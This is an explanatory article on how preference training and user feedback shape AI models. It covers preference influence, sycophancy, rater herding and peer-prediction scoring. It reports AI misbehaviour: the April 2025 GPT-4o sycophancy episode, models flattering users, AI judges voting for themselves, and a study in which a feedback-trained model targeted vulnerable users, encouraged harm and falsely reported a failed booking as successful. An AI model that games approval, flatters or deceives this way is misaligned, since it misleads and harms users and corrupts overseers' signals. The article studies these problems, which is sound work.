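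Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers suggest that some of the increase may come from people discovering more uses for the models. When they included every subject, diversity fell for both models.

A more specific prediction was that diversity would start to fall faster whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. But for the last version of GPT-3.5-turbo, most of the alternative measures showed no significant change. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for the date, language and length of their conversations, among other things. All six measures of diversity were lower after version changes, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

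Changes in who uses a chatbot, and for what, could produce similar patterns. People who find it unhelpful tend to leave, and those who stay may have more in common. Users may also move some tasks from one model to another, which could make messages to GPT-4 less varied and messages to GPT-3.5-turbo more varied. The GPT-4 data also has a four-month gap. Following individual users reduces some of these problems, but people can change what they use a chatbot for without changing what they believe.

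Even if the new versions did cause the drops, a feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version may differ in its abilities, its refusals or the length of its answers, and any of these could affect what people ask next. To show that training on influenced users matters, a company would have to compare two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent users. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments. The data also records which subjects people raised, not which of two answers they preferred.

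### Where the loop can break

Researchers have observed some steps of the loop separately. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that ideas generated by a model are more alike than those of people working without AI, so a model can narrow what its users see. Experiments have shown that a chatbot's word choices affect which words people prefer minutes later. But researchers have only simulated or assumed the next step, in which those changed preferences shape the next model, and they have proved where the loop ends up only for simplified mathematical models. No study has followed real users and the models trained on their preferences through the whole loop.

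The loop could be weaker in practice because developers also use training material that doesn't come from users' choices, such as automatically checked solutions in mathematics. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that training after the first stage now often includes synthetic data based on written specifications of how a model should behave, although human feedback remains central.

Fresh human data also helps, especially if nobody selects which outputs to recycle. Hardt shows that without selection, any steady share of fresh data is enough to remove the distortion over time. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the remaining distortion shrinks by a tenth every round. Selection makes the distortion harder to remove, as in the two-style example, where outside data had to exceed 20%. It is harder still when someone deliberately manipulates the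 selections. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from such manipulation.

Using several different models may also help. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided the same training data among different numbers of models and let them train on their own output for ten rounds. Using more than one model reduced the damage. People can add variety too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier experiments, that AI-only groups lost diversity when they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better.

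Finally, people may tire of what they see too often. Wei and colleagues assume that exposure always draws preferences towards the model's output, but the later decline of "delve" in podcasts hints that it can put people off. If readers react to a whole style this way, b in Hardt's formula is negative and the loop corrects itself. With b = −0.5, a lasting preference of 0.4 would produce a learned gap of about 0.27 instead of 0.8.

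## Can training reward a model for changing what people want?

In the loops described so far, people's tastes change as a side effect, and the training does not favour answers that change tastes more. But if the training also counts how satisfied the same people are later, an answer can earn a high total reward because it makes them easier to please. Training will then make such answers more common, even if neither the developer nor the model intends this.

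*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out a mathematical framework for cases where an AI can change what people want. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single reward function, a fixed rule for scoring actions. In this framework, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, so the same answer may score differently afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have.

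### An answer that pays off later

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to comment on a chapter, and a month later on another one. Each time, the chatbot can offer frank criticism or praise. At first, she would score criticism 6 and praise 4. If she receives criticism the first time, her tastes stay the same. If she receives praise, she gets used to it and would then score praise 9 and criticism 3.

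| Preferences used to judge both answers | Criticism both times | Praise both times |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has when she reads each answer | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Her original preferences | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Her changed preferences | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

If a developer adds up the rater's scores as she gives them, praise gets the higher total, because it loses 2 points the first time and gains 3 the second. This outcome is clearly worse by her original preferences and better by her changed ones.

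The result also depends on the *horizon*, the number of answers whose scores count in training. Criticism scores higher than praise if only the first answer counts (6 to 4), but praise scores higher over ten answers (85 to 60). Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences. A long enough horizon always favours causing the change if the person's average score can be higher after it than it could ever be without it.

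A short horizon isn't necessarily safer, though. Clickbait attracts clicks today but makes people trust a site less, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will show it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Ordinary RLHF usually scores each answer once and ignores the user's later ratings, so it wouldn't reward the first round of praise for its delayed effect. Pairwise labels could show that the novelist now prefers praise to criticism, but not that she has become more satisfied overall, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores. A running count of her thumbs-up ratings could show that her overall satisfaction has risen.

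An answer can influence its own score. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters judge an answer after reading it, so training can favour flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward information if these win the rater over.

### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in the preferences they use to judge the AI's actions. They find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

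| Notion | What the AI should maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Satisfaction with the whole history, by the person's preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | Satisfaction by the person's preferences at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the person unhappy |
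| Natural shifts reward | Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | Can't improve on those preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Immediate satisfaction only | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
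| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Outcomes at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could have | Often allows only inaction |

An AI trained to satisfy people's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them, because their later preferences don't count, but it can hold people to preferences they no longer have. Carroll and colleagues give the example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it. And if AI has already shaped someone's preferences when the developer measures them, this approach preserves the influence. Collecting new labels may not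 help, since the person may ask for more of the same.

The novelist's case shows how the cautious approach can rule out everything useful. Suppose that if the chatbot stays silent, a friend comments instead, and each of the friend's two comments is worth 5.5 points by either set of the novelist's preferences, for a total of 11. Two rounds of criticism from the chatbot are worth only 6 by her changed preferences, and two rounds of praise are worth only 8 by her original ones. One round of each is worth 12 by her changed preferences but only 10 by her original ones. Each of these options is worth less than 11 by one set of preferences, so the chatbot has to stay silent.

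Some influence is welcome. The same numbers could describe a music teacher who assigns exercises that a pupil dislikes at first and later enjoys, and most people would approve of that. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story can reverse our judgement of a case without changing its mathematics, so a developer can't tell from the scores alone which influence is acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the AI knows how people's preferences will change. The examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would.

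### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer giving users' approval too much weight is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

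OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of its launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

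This is good evidence that optimising for approval can produce answers that the developer itself considers bad for users, but it isn't evidence that the update changed anyone's preferences. Many users may already have liked being agreed with, in which case the model moved towards their existing taste. OpenAI did not report comparing people's tastes before and after the update, which was fully available for only a few days. The update also combined several changes, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to those answers.

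In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation sounds more like the clickbait example than the novelist's. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period might reveal that people tire of flattery, but training on that measure would create the incentive in the novelist's example. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any training on thumbs-up data risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

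### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far such training can go when approval is the main signal. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

One of the four settings Williams and colleagues tested resembles the novelist's case, though they acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who did it had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the chatbot's later answers more highly. After training, the chatbot left out the risks, and users chose the harmful action far more often. The chatbot's early answers earned reward through their effect on the user, as praise did with the novelist,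 but they changed what the user did and then experienced rather than the user's lasting tastes.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about problems such as substance abuse, and only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably have missed the problem too.

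The remedies worked only partly. In the setting about personal problems, adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In a third setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

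The experiment can't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. It also doesn't confirm that longer horizons make things worse. When Williams and colleagues extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. They expect paid raters to be harder to exploit individually, since the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Raters who talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's did, are an exception.

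Some evidence comes from real users. *Who's in Charge?* analyses conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more of this potential. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

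Approval in the moment can differ from a person's later judgement. *Who's in Charge?* also describes users who sent someone, such as a partner or relative, a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Some said the message hadn't sounded like them. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common among those users rated. The cause is unknown, though a change in who gives feedback could be part of it.

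### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether an AI's agreement changes people's judgement and whether people like being agreed with. The researchers first showed 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selecting only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

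In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

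In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were even larger. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence.

So agreement influenced people's judgement and earned better ratings, and training would need both effects to reward influence. But Cheng and colleagues did not show that the influence caused the better ratings. People may rate agreement highly just because it is pleasant, whether or not it changes their mind. The experiments also don't show whether one agreeable conversation makes people want more agreement in the next, as in the novelist's case. Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable AI only with a disapproving one, leaving out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval.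 So we can't tell how either compares with a neutral AI.

### Are models becoming more sycophantic?

Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that models are becoming steadily more sycophantic, a trend we might expect if users reward agreement and developers train on those rewards. They sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment on everyday decisions to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it, but this tendency had increased only slightly since 2024, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

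Their participants didn't seem to want more sycophancy either. On five-point scales, they rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though this difference was marginally significant.

This is compatible with what Cheng and colleagues found. Their participants preferred an AI that agreed to one that disapproved, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may want a fair amount of agreement and no more, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models are already close to that level. Training on approval would then make a blunt model more agreeable but not extremely flattering. This limit would be less reassuring if the level people want rises with exposure,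 which neither study tested. The topics also differed, as Conlon and Schwardmann asked mostly about economic choices, and they accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved.

The incentive could also exist without producing a clear trend, because developers may be working against it. OpenAI had a reward signal that limited sycophancy, and after the April 2025 episode it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

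Tests of single opening messages may also underestimate how much excessive agreement regular users see. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students. When they gave models a summary of what a user had said, like the "memory" chatbots keep, excessive agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1. So a chatbot can become more agreeable to a particular user without retraining.

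Sycophancy is also hard to compare across models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source and the models should have changed their answers, they adopted it 27% and 98% of the time, respectively. Opus 5's low score may therefore partly reflect a tendency to keep its answer even when it should change it.

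It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from preference labels. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's ratings made models more sycophantic. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out that many papers name preference training as the main cause without testing this. If much of the sycophancy arises earlier in training, its overall level is a poor guide to how strongly users' approval leads models to agree with them.

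## How can ratings be collected so that raters herd less?

Developers can collect new labels in a way that keeps out some social influences and makes others measurable. They can't remove social influence from existing labels without knowing how strong it was. The table lists the main choices in collecting labels, roughly in the order researchers would make them.

| Choice | Influence it addresses | Main cost |
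|---|---|---|
| Recruit people with different exposure to AI | Changed tastes | Light users are harder to find |
| Save a private judgement before showing anything | Visible votes, AI suggestions | Two steps for each item |
| Hide vote counts and names | Visible votes, loyalty to a brand | Raters can't learn from well-informed votes |
| Randomise the order of answers and items | Shared cues from the layout | Very little |
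| Withhold AI suggestions, or show them to a random group | AI suggestions | Raters may overlook more |
| Allow "no preference" | Following a cue on close calls | Fewer decisive labels |
| Repeat some items | None, but it measures stability | Paying twice for the same comparison |
| Keep minority labels | Expected checks | Some careless labels stay in |

### From recruitment to the finished dataset

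Recruitment is the main chance to address tastes that chatbots have already changed. If developers recruit some people who rarely use chatbots, they can at least check whether those people prefer different answers, though not whether chatbots caused the difference. Such people may be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI in public debate, describes a study in which people were less willing to join AI-assisted discussions, especially if they were sceptical about AI. A project that pays people to rate chatbots probably also attracts too few sceptics, so the developer may have to seek them out or give their labels extra weight.

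Evidence from outside AI strongly supports collecting judgements privately. In *From Audience to Evaluator*, Botelho (2024) studied a platform where investment professionals anonymously rate each other's stock recommendations. The platform hid the first four ratings of each recommendation and then displayed their average. According to the summary *We Follow The Herd When Ratings Are Used*, later ratings were 54–63% closer to that average, and the change was immediate. Specialists in the relevant industry followed the average less. The hidden ratings had not predicted how the stocks would perform, so raters had little reason to defer to them.

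Some of that convergence may be due to who chose to rate, because 4% of viewers submitted a rating when a score was visible, compared with 10% when it wasn't. A developer can rule this out by having every rater save an answer before seeing the votes. But people tend to stick to an answer they have written down, as Deutsch and Gerard found, so a second answer given after seeing the votes will understate how much the votes would have influenced someone who hadn't already answered.

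When information is hidden from raters, they can still rely on what they already know. In *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025) studied managers who could no longer see their employees' self-ratings. The managers' ratings followed the self-ratings less closely, but the gaps between groups of employees stayed the same, because managers relied on the previous years' ratings. Similarly, a paid rater who has had months of feedback can guess what the employer likes without seeing a vote count.

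Randomising the order of the answers has a more limited purpose. Individual raters still favour whichever answer comes first, but their errors cancel out. Suppose the private gap between answers A and B is 0.4, and appearing first adds 0.2 to an answer's score. If every rater sees A first, the reward model learns a gap of 0.6. If half see B first, about 60% of all raters choose A, and the model learns a gap of roughly 0.4.

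AI suggestions need the same treatment as votes. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's picks that a majority of raters also marked roughly doubled when raters saw those picks. If a developer shows AI suggestions only to a randomly chosen group of raters, it can measure the effect of the suggestions and still use the other raters' labels to test AI judges.

Raters sometimes need help, though, because they can't check a technical answer themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. People who questioned an AI that argued for one answer became no more accurate (51.3% before, 48.8% after), while those who read a debate between two copies of the AI improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. This suggests that showing raters arguments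 for both sides is safer than giving them a single recommendation. But each group had fewer than 100 people, and the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

People without a preference are the easiest to sway, and forcing them to choose gives them a reason to look for a cue. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) reports a workshop in which participants compared the outputs of two versions of an AI model and could answer "neutral". In 2,100 comparisons, they answered "neutral" 1,100 times, preferred the version trained on human preferences 700 times, and preferred the original 300 times. If they had been forced to choose, the trained version could have won anywhere from 33% to 86% of the comparisons, depending on which cue people followed when they were neutral.

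The developer still has to decide what to do with the neutral answers. If it drops them, the trained version wins 70% of the remaining comparisons, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.85. If it counts each one as half a vote for each side, the trained version's share is 60% and the gap is about 0.4. Dropping them hides that most people saw little difference. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, also warns that excluding "no opinion" answers may bias the sample, because people who form a view during the event may differ from those who arrived with one.

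Giving raters some of the same items again helps developers decide which disagreements to keep. A rater who disagrees with others but gives the same answer a month later probably holds a real minority view, while one whose answer changes may not. This matters in long projects. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that agreement among people labelling the sentiment of political texts in Setswana fell from a kappa of 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches. The most common disagreement, between "negative" and "neutral", reflected real ambiguity in the language, but some people had also begun to label without paying attention. Speed did not identify the less reliable work, so a developer can't just discard the fastest answers.

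Keeping each person's label, not only the majority's, preserves minority opinions for later analysis, as *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) points out. It might also change how people rate, because raters who believe that an unusual answer won't count against them have less reason to guess what others think.

### An experiment with 1,000 comparisons

A developer can measure the effect of visible votes while collecting usable labels. Suppose five people working alone have already judged each of 1,000 comparisons. A new rater then judges each comparison, with the earlier majority shown for 500 chosen at random and hidden for the other 500. The developer counts how often the new rater's choice matches the majority in each group.

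| | Blind | Majority shown |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 500 | 500 |
| New rater matches the majority | 300 (60%) | 340 (68%) |

In this invented result, showing the majority raises agreement by 8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.68 × 0.32/500) ≈ 0.03,

or 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14. The votes almost certainly had some influence, but it could be slight or substantial. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 9 points. To detect an effect of 3 points equally reliably, the developer would need around 8,700 comparisons. If only 200 of the original 1,000 are close calls, the standard error for those alone is about 7 points, although that is where we would expect the most herding.

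The calculation assumes that the labels are independent. If 50 raters judge 20 comparisons each and every rater works in only one of the two conditions, their personal habits add to the error. With a correlation of 0.05 between one person's labels, the standard error rises from 3 to about 4.2 points. Giving every rater both kinds of comparison removes most of this extra error, but raters who have seen a few majority votes may start to guess the majority on the blind items. Having everyone do the blind half first prevents that, but then a difference between the halves could come from practice as well as from the votes.

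The blind labels aren't influenced by visible votes, but they don't necessarily record private preferences. If all the raters believe that their employer likes long answers, or have come to like chatbot prose, this affects both halves and cancels out of the difference. To measure how raters respond to expecting checks, the developer would have to vary the expectation, for example by telling a random half of raters that it will compare their labels with other people's. Tastes that took years to form are much harder to vary in an experiment.

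### Correcting labels or shaping them

How a developer trains raters and words the questions can also change what raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this deliberately to make people's choices fit the formula that a training algorithm assumes. Their participants compared short routes in a grid-based driving game, not AI answers. A route lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

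The two reasonable measures for comparing such routes are *partial return*, the number of points the vehicle collects on the way, and *regret*, how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A route that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal can do well on partial return and badly on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one measure or the other and compared them with a control group.

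| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number for each route | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people the rule | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach the rule in one game and test it in another | 10 | Significant | No shift |
| Change the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

The changes to the question were slight. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording the question can also encourage the wrong rule. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards the regret rule instead.

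Displaying the numbers changed participants' choices even though nobody told them to use the numbers. Any rating page that shows a score beside an answer may influence raters in the same way.

Most of the interventions also led the algorithm to learn better rewards. But when people learned to use partial return in the original game, the algorithm performed worse even though their choices fitted the assumed formula better, so a better fit doesn't prove that the labels are better.

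Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught everyone the game's scoring, so they knew what the algorithm ought to learn and could check whether the rewards had improved. Nobody has a comparable standard for poems or advice. A developer would get consistent, predictable labels whether it taught raters that thorough answers are better or taught them to notice factual errors. To see what the training had changed, the developer would have to compare those labels with labels from untrained raters.

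Teaching raters to check facts improves the measurement if the developer needs labels for accuracy, but if the developer wants to know what the public prefers, it replaces some of the public's priorities with the developer's. Raters may also have their own aims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted.

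### Should raters discuss their answers?

Keeping raters apart prevents them from copying each other, but also from learning from each other. The Delphi method, long used in forecasting, tries to prevent only the copying. Participants first give their own judgement, then receive anonymous feedback on what others said, sometimes with reasons, and may revise their answers. *BARD* (2020), which describes a version for analysing complex problems, notes that answering before seeing the feedback makes the initial judgements more independent. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), Delphi groups can forecast more accurately than unstructured ones, but the extra rounds take time and participants drop out.

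Discussion can work very well on questions with a correct answer. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), the average of four estimates that small groups had agreed on was more accurate than the average of 5,180 people's initial estimates. The benefit seems to come partly from reasoning together. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues, 2026), groups told to break each problem into parts did better than groups told to combine their first guesses.

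Other experiments are less encouraging about discussion. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, found that communication made groups more accurate about political facts when individuals tended to be wrong, but less accurate when individuals tended to be right. For the questions in Carro and colleagues' study, discussion added work without improving accuracy. Accuracy in the discussion groups rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read the AI debate, and was 62.2% after they talked about it for 3–10 minutes. Combining separate judgements by majority vote gave 62.5% accuracy, or 65.3% if confident votes counted for more.

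When there is no correct answer, it is harder to tell persuasion from conformity. In the polls that *Beyond Polarization* analyses, the support people expressed for a position during discussion strongly predicted which way opinions moved. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, and it also held for participants who only listened. This looks like a mixture of persuasion and conformity. The change may not come from the discussion, since *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) cites experiments in which the briefing materials seemed to matter more than the group.

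*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a small project in which people labelled sentences for prejudice, first alone and then together. Half of them had privately marked certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic, a label the group never used for those sentences. In the group, they also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" and chose "unrelated" instead. They may have clarified the categories, or they may have avoided a verdict they would have had to defend. These differences were visible only because the project had collected private labels first.

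AI can organise the exchange so that participants never confront each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Members of a small group each privately wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the one that would win a vote based on those predictions. Members then privately criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

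In a direct comparison, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had been trained and were offered a bonus for winning. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The AI may not have been essential for this, because human mediators increased agreement about as much, according to the forum post *Habermas Machine*.

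For a developer collecting preference labels, reduced division may not be a success. Support for the majority position increased, and every participant had read a statement presented as the group's common ground, which is a strong cue about what others think. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system predicts rankings with a reward model trained on earlier participants' rankings. The statement is therefore also a product of preference training, chosen because people are likely to approve of it. However, the system's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and its revisions gave the minority extra weight.

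A sensible compromise is to collect a private label from each rater, let raters exchange reasons anonymously without seeing a tally of the labels, and then collect a second private label. The developer can use the second label for questions of fact and of how to interpret instructions, where another rater may have noticed something important. For questions of taste, the first label is better because it records what raters wanted before they heard from others.

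### Would AI raters herd less?

Developers can easily blind an AI judge to other verdicts, because it faces no pressure from colleagues and can judge each comparison with no memory of the last. Blinding is also necessary, because AI models often follow other verdicts when shown them.

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four models from different companies answered difficult science questions and voted on the answers. The first answer to receive a vote went on to win 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% of the time when models could see earlier votes. Some of this increase may be learning, because the visible votes came with reasons, but the models also cited the majority itself as a reason. When models were shown who had written each answer, they voted for themselves more often, and the share of ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%.

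Attributing answers to an authority has a similar effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) told four models how others had supposedly answered yes-or-no questions. When nine "experts" all gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for nine other AI models. Without this information, the models were wrong on 10–12% of these questions. The result means that an AI judge is a poor check on expert labels it has already seen, although trusting experts is usually reasonable and the models were given no indication that these experts were right only half the time.

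Answers to opinion questions may be easier to shift than answers to factual ones. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) showed a model a peer's answer that matched the model's own second choice. The model switched on 61% and 69% of questions in two sets of opinion surveys, but on only 9% in a set of science questions. Changing the prompt to control this tendency had little effect, so hiding other raters' verdicts is safer than telling a judge to ignore them.

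Discussion among AI judges has much the same risks as discussion among people. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. But discussion improved the results of panels of seven judges drawn from several models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) likewise found that groups of three different models gained from discussion, while groups of copies did not. Many of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or are small, so stronger judges may behave differently.

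Copies of a model can give highly correlated verdicts even if they never communicate. If the verdicts of ten copies have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, they contain about as much information as 1.2 independent verdicts (10/(1 + 9 × 0.8)). Using models from several companies should help, but only to the extent that their training differs.

AI models aren't a reliable way to study how people herd. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used records of 500 human discussions of a logic puzzle and found that groups of language models replaying them agreed more than the people had.

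Blinding also can't remove the tastes and guesses that an AI judge may have learned from earlier human labels. A developer could check for these by comparing the judge's verdicts with new, blind human labels, but would then have to pay for some of the human work that the judge was supposed to replace.

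## Can scoring rules reward independent judgement?

Hiding other people's votes stops raters from copying them, but raters can still guess what others think, and a bonus for agreement gives them a reason to report that guess. The developer can pay for correctness instead when a question has a correct answer, but a label for which of two poems is better can only be compared with other people's labels. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that score a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. Under certain assumptions, honest reporting then earns the most, even for raters who expect to be in the minority.

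### Labels as forecasts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, treat each report as a forecast of what another rater will report. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one pleases 85% of the people who try it, and a poor one 45%. The organiser knows these figures. If a rater says she liked the product, the organiser calculates a 71% chance that another rater liked it too. If she says she disliked it, the chance is 54%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability this forecast gave to the other rater's actual report.

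Suppose a rater disliked an item, but another rater is still slightly more likely than not to have liked it. A bonus for agreement would reward her for saying she liked it too. Peer prediction instead turns her report into a forecast of the other rater's report and scores that forecast. If she lied, she would be scored on a forecast that she has reason to think is too high.

| Her report | Forecast that the other rater liked it | Her expected score |
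|---|---|---|
| Disliked (honest) | 54% | 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 |
| Liked (false) | 71% | 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75 |

The organiser can add a fixed payment so that nobody owes money. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the organiser's arithmetic and the other rater's honesty.

The advantage of honesty is small here. At 10 cents a point, lying would cost her less than a cent on average, while luck could change her pay for a false report by 9 cents. Miller and colleagues show that a large enough multiplier outweighs any fixed benefit from lying, but it also multiplies the effect of luck. The organiser would have to pay more than 70 cents a point to outweigh a 5-cent benefit, and luck could then change her pay for a single label by more than 60 cents.

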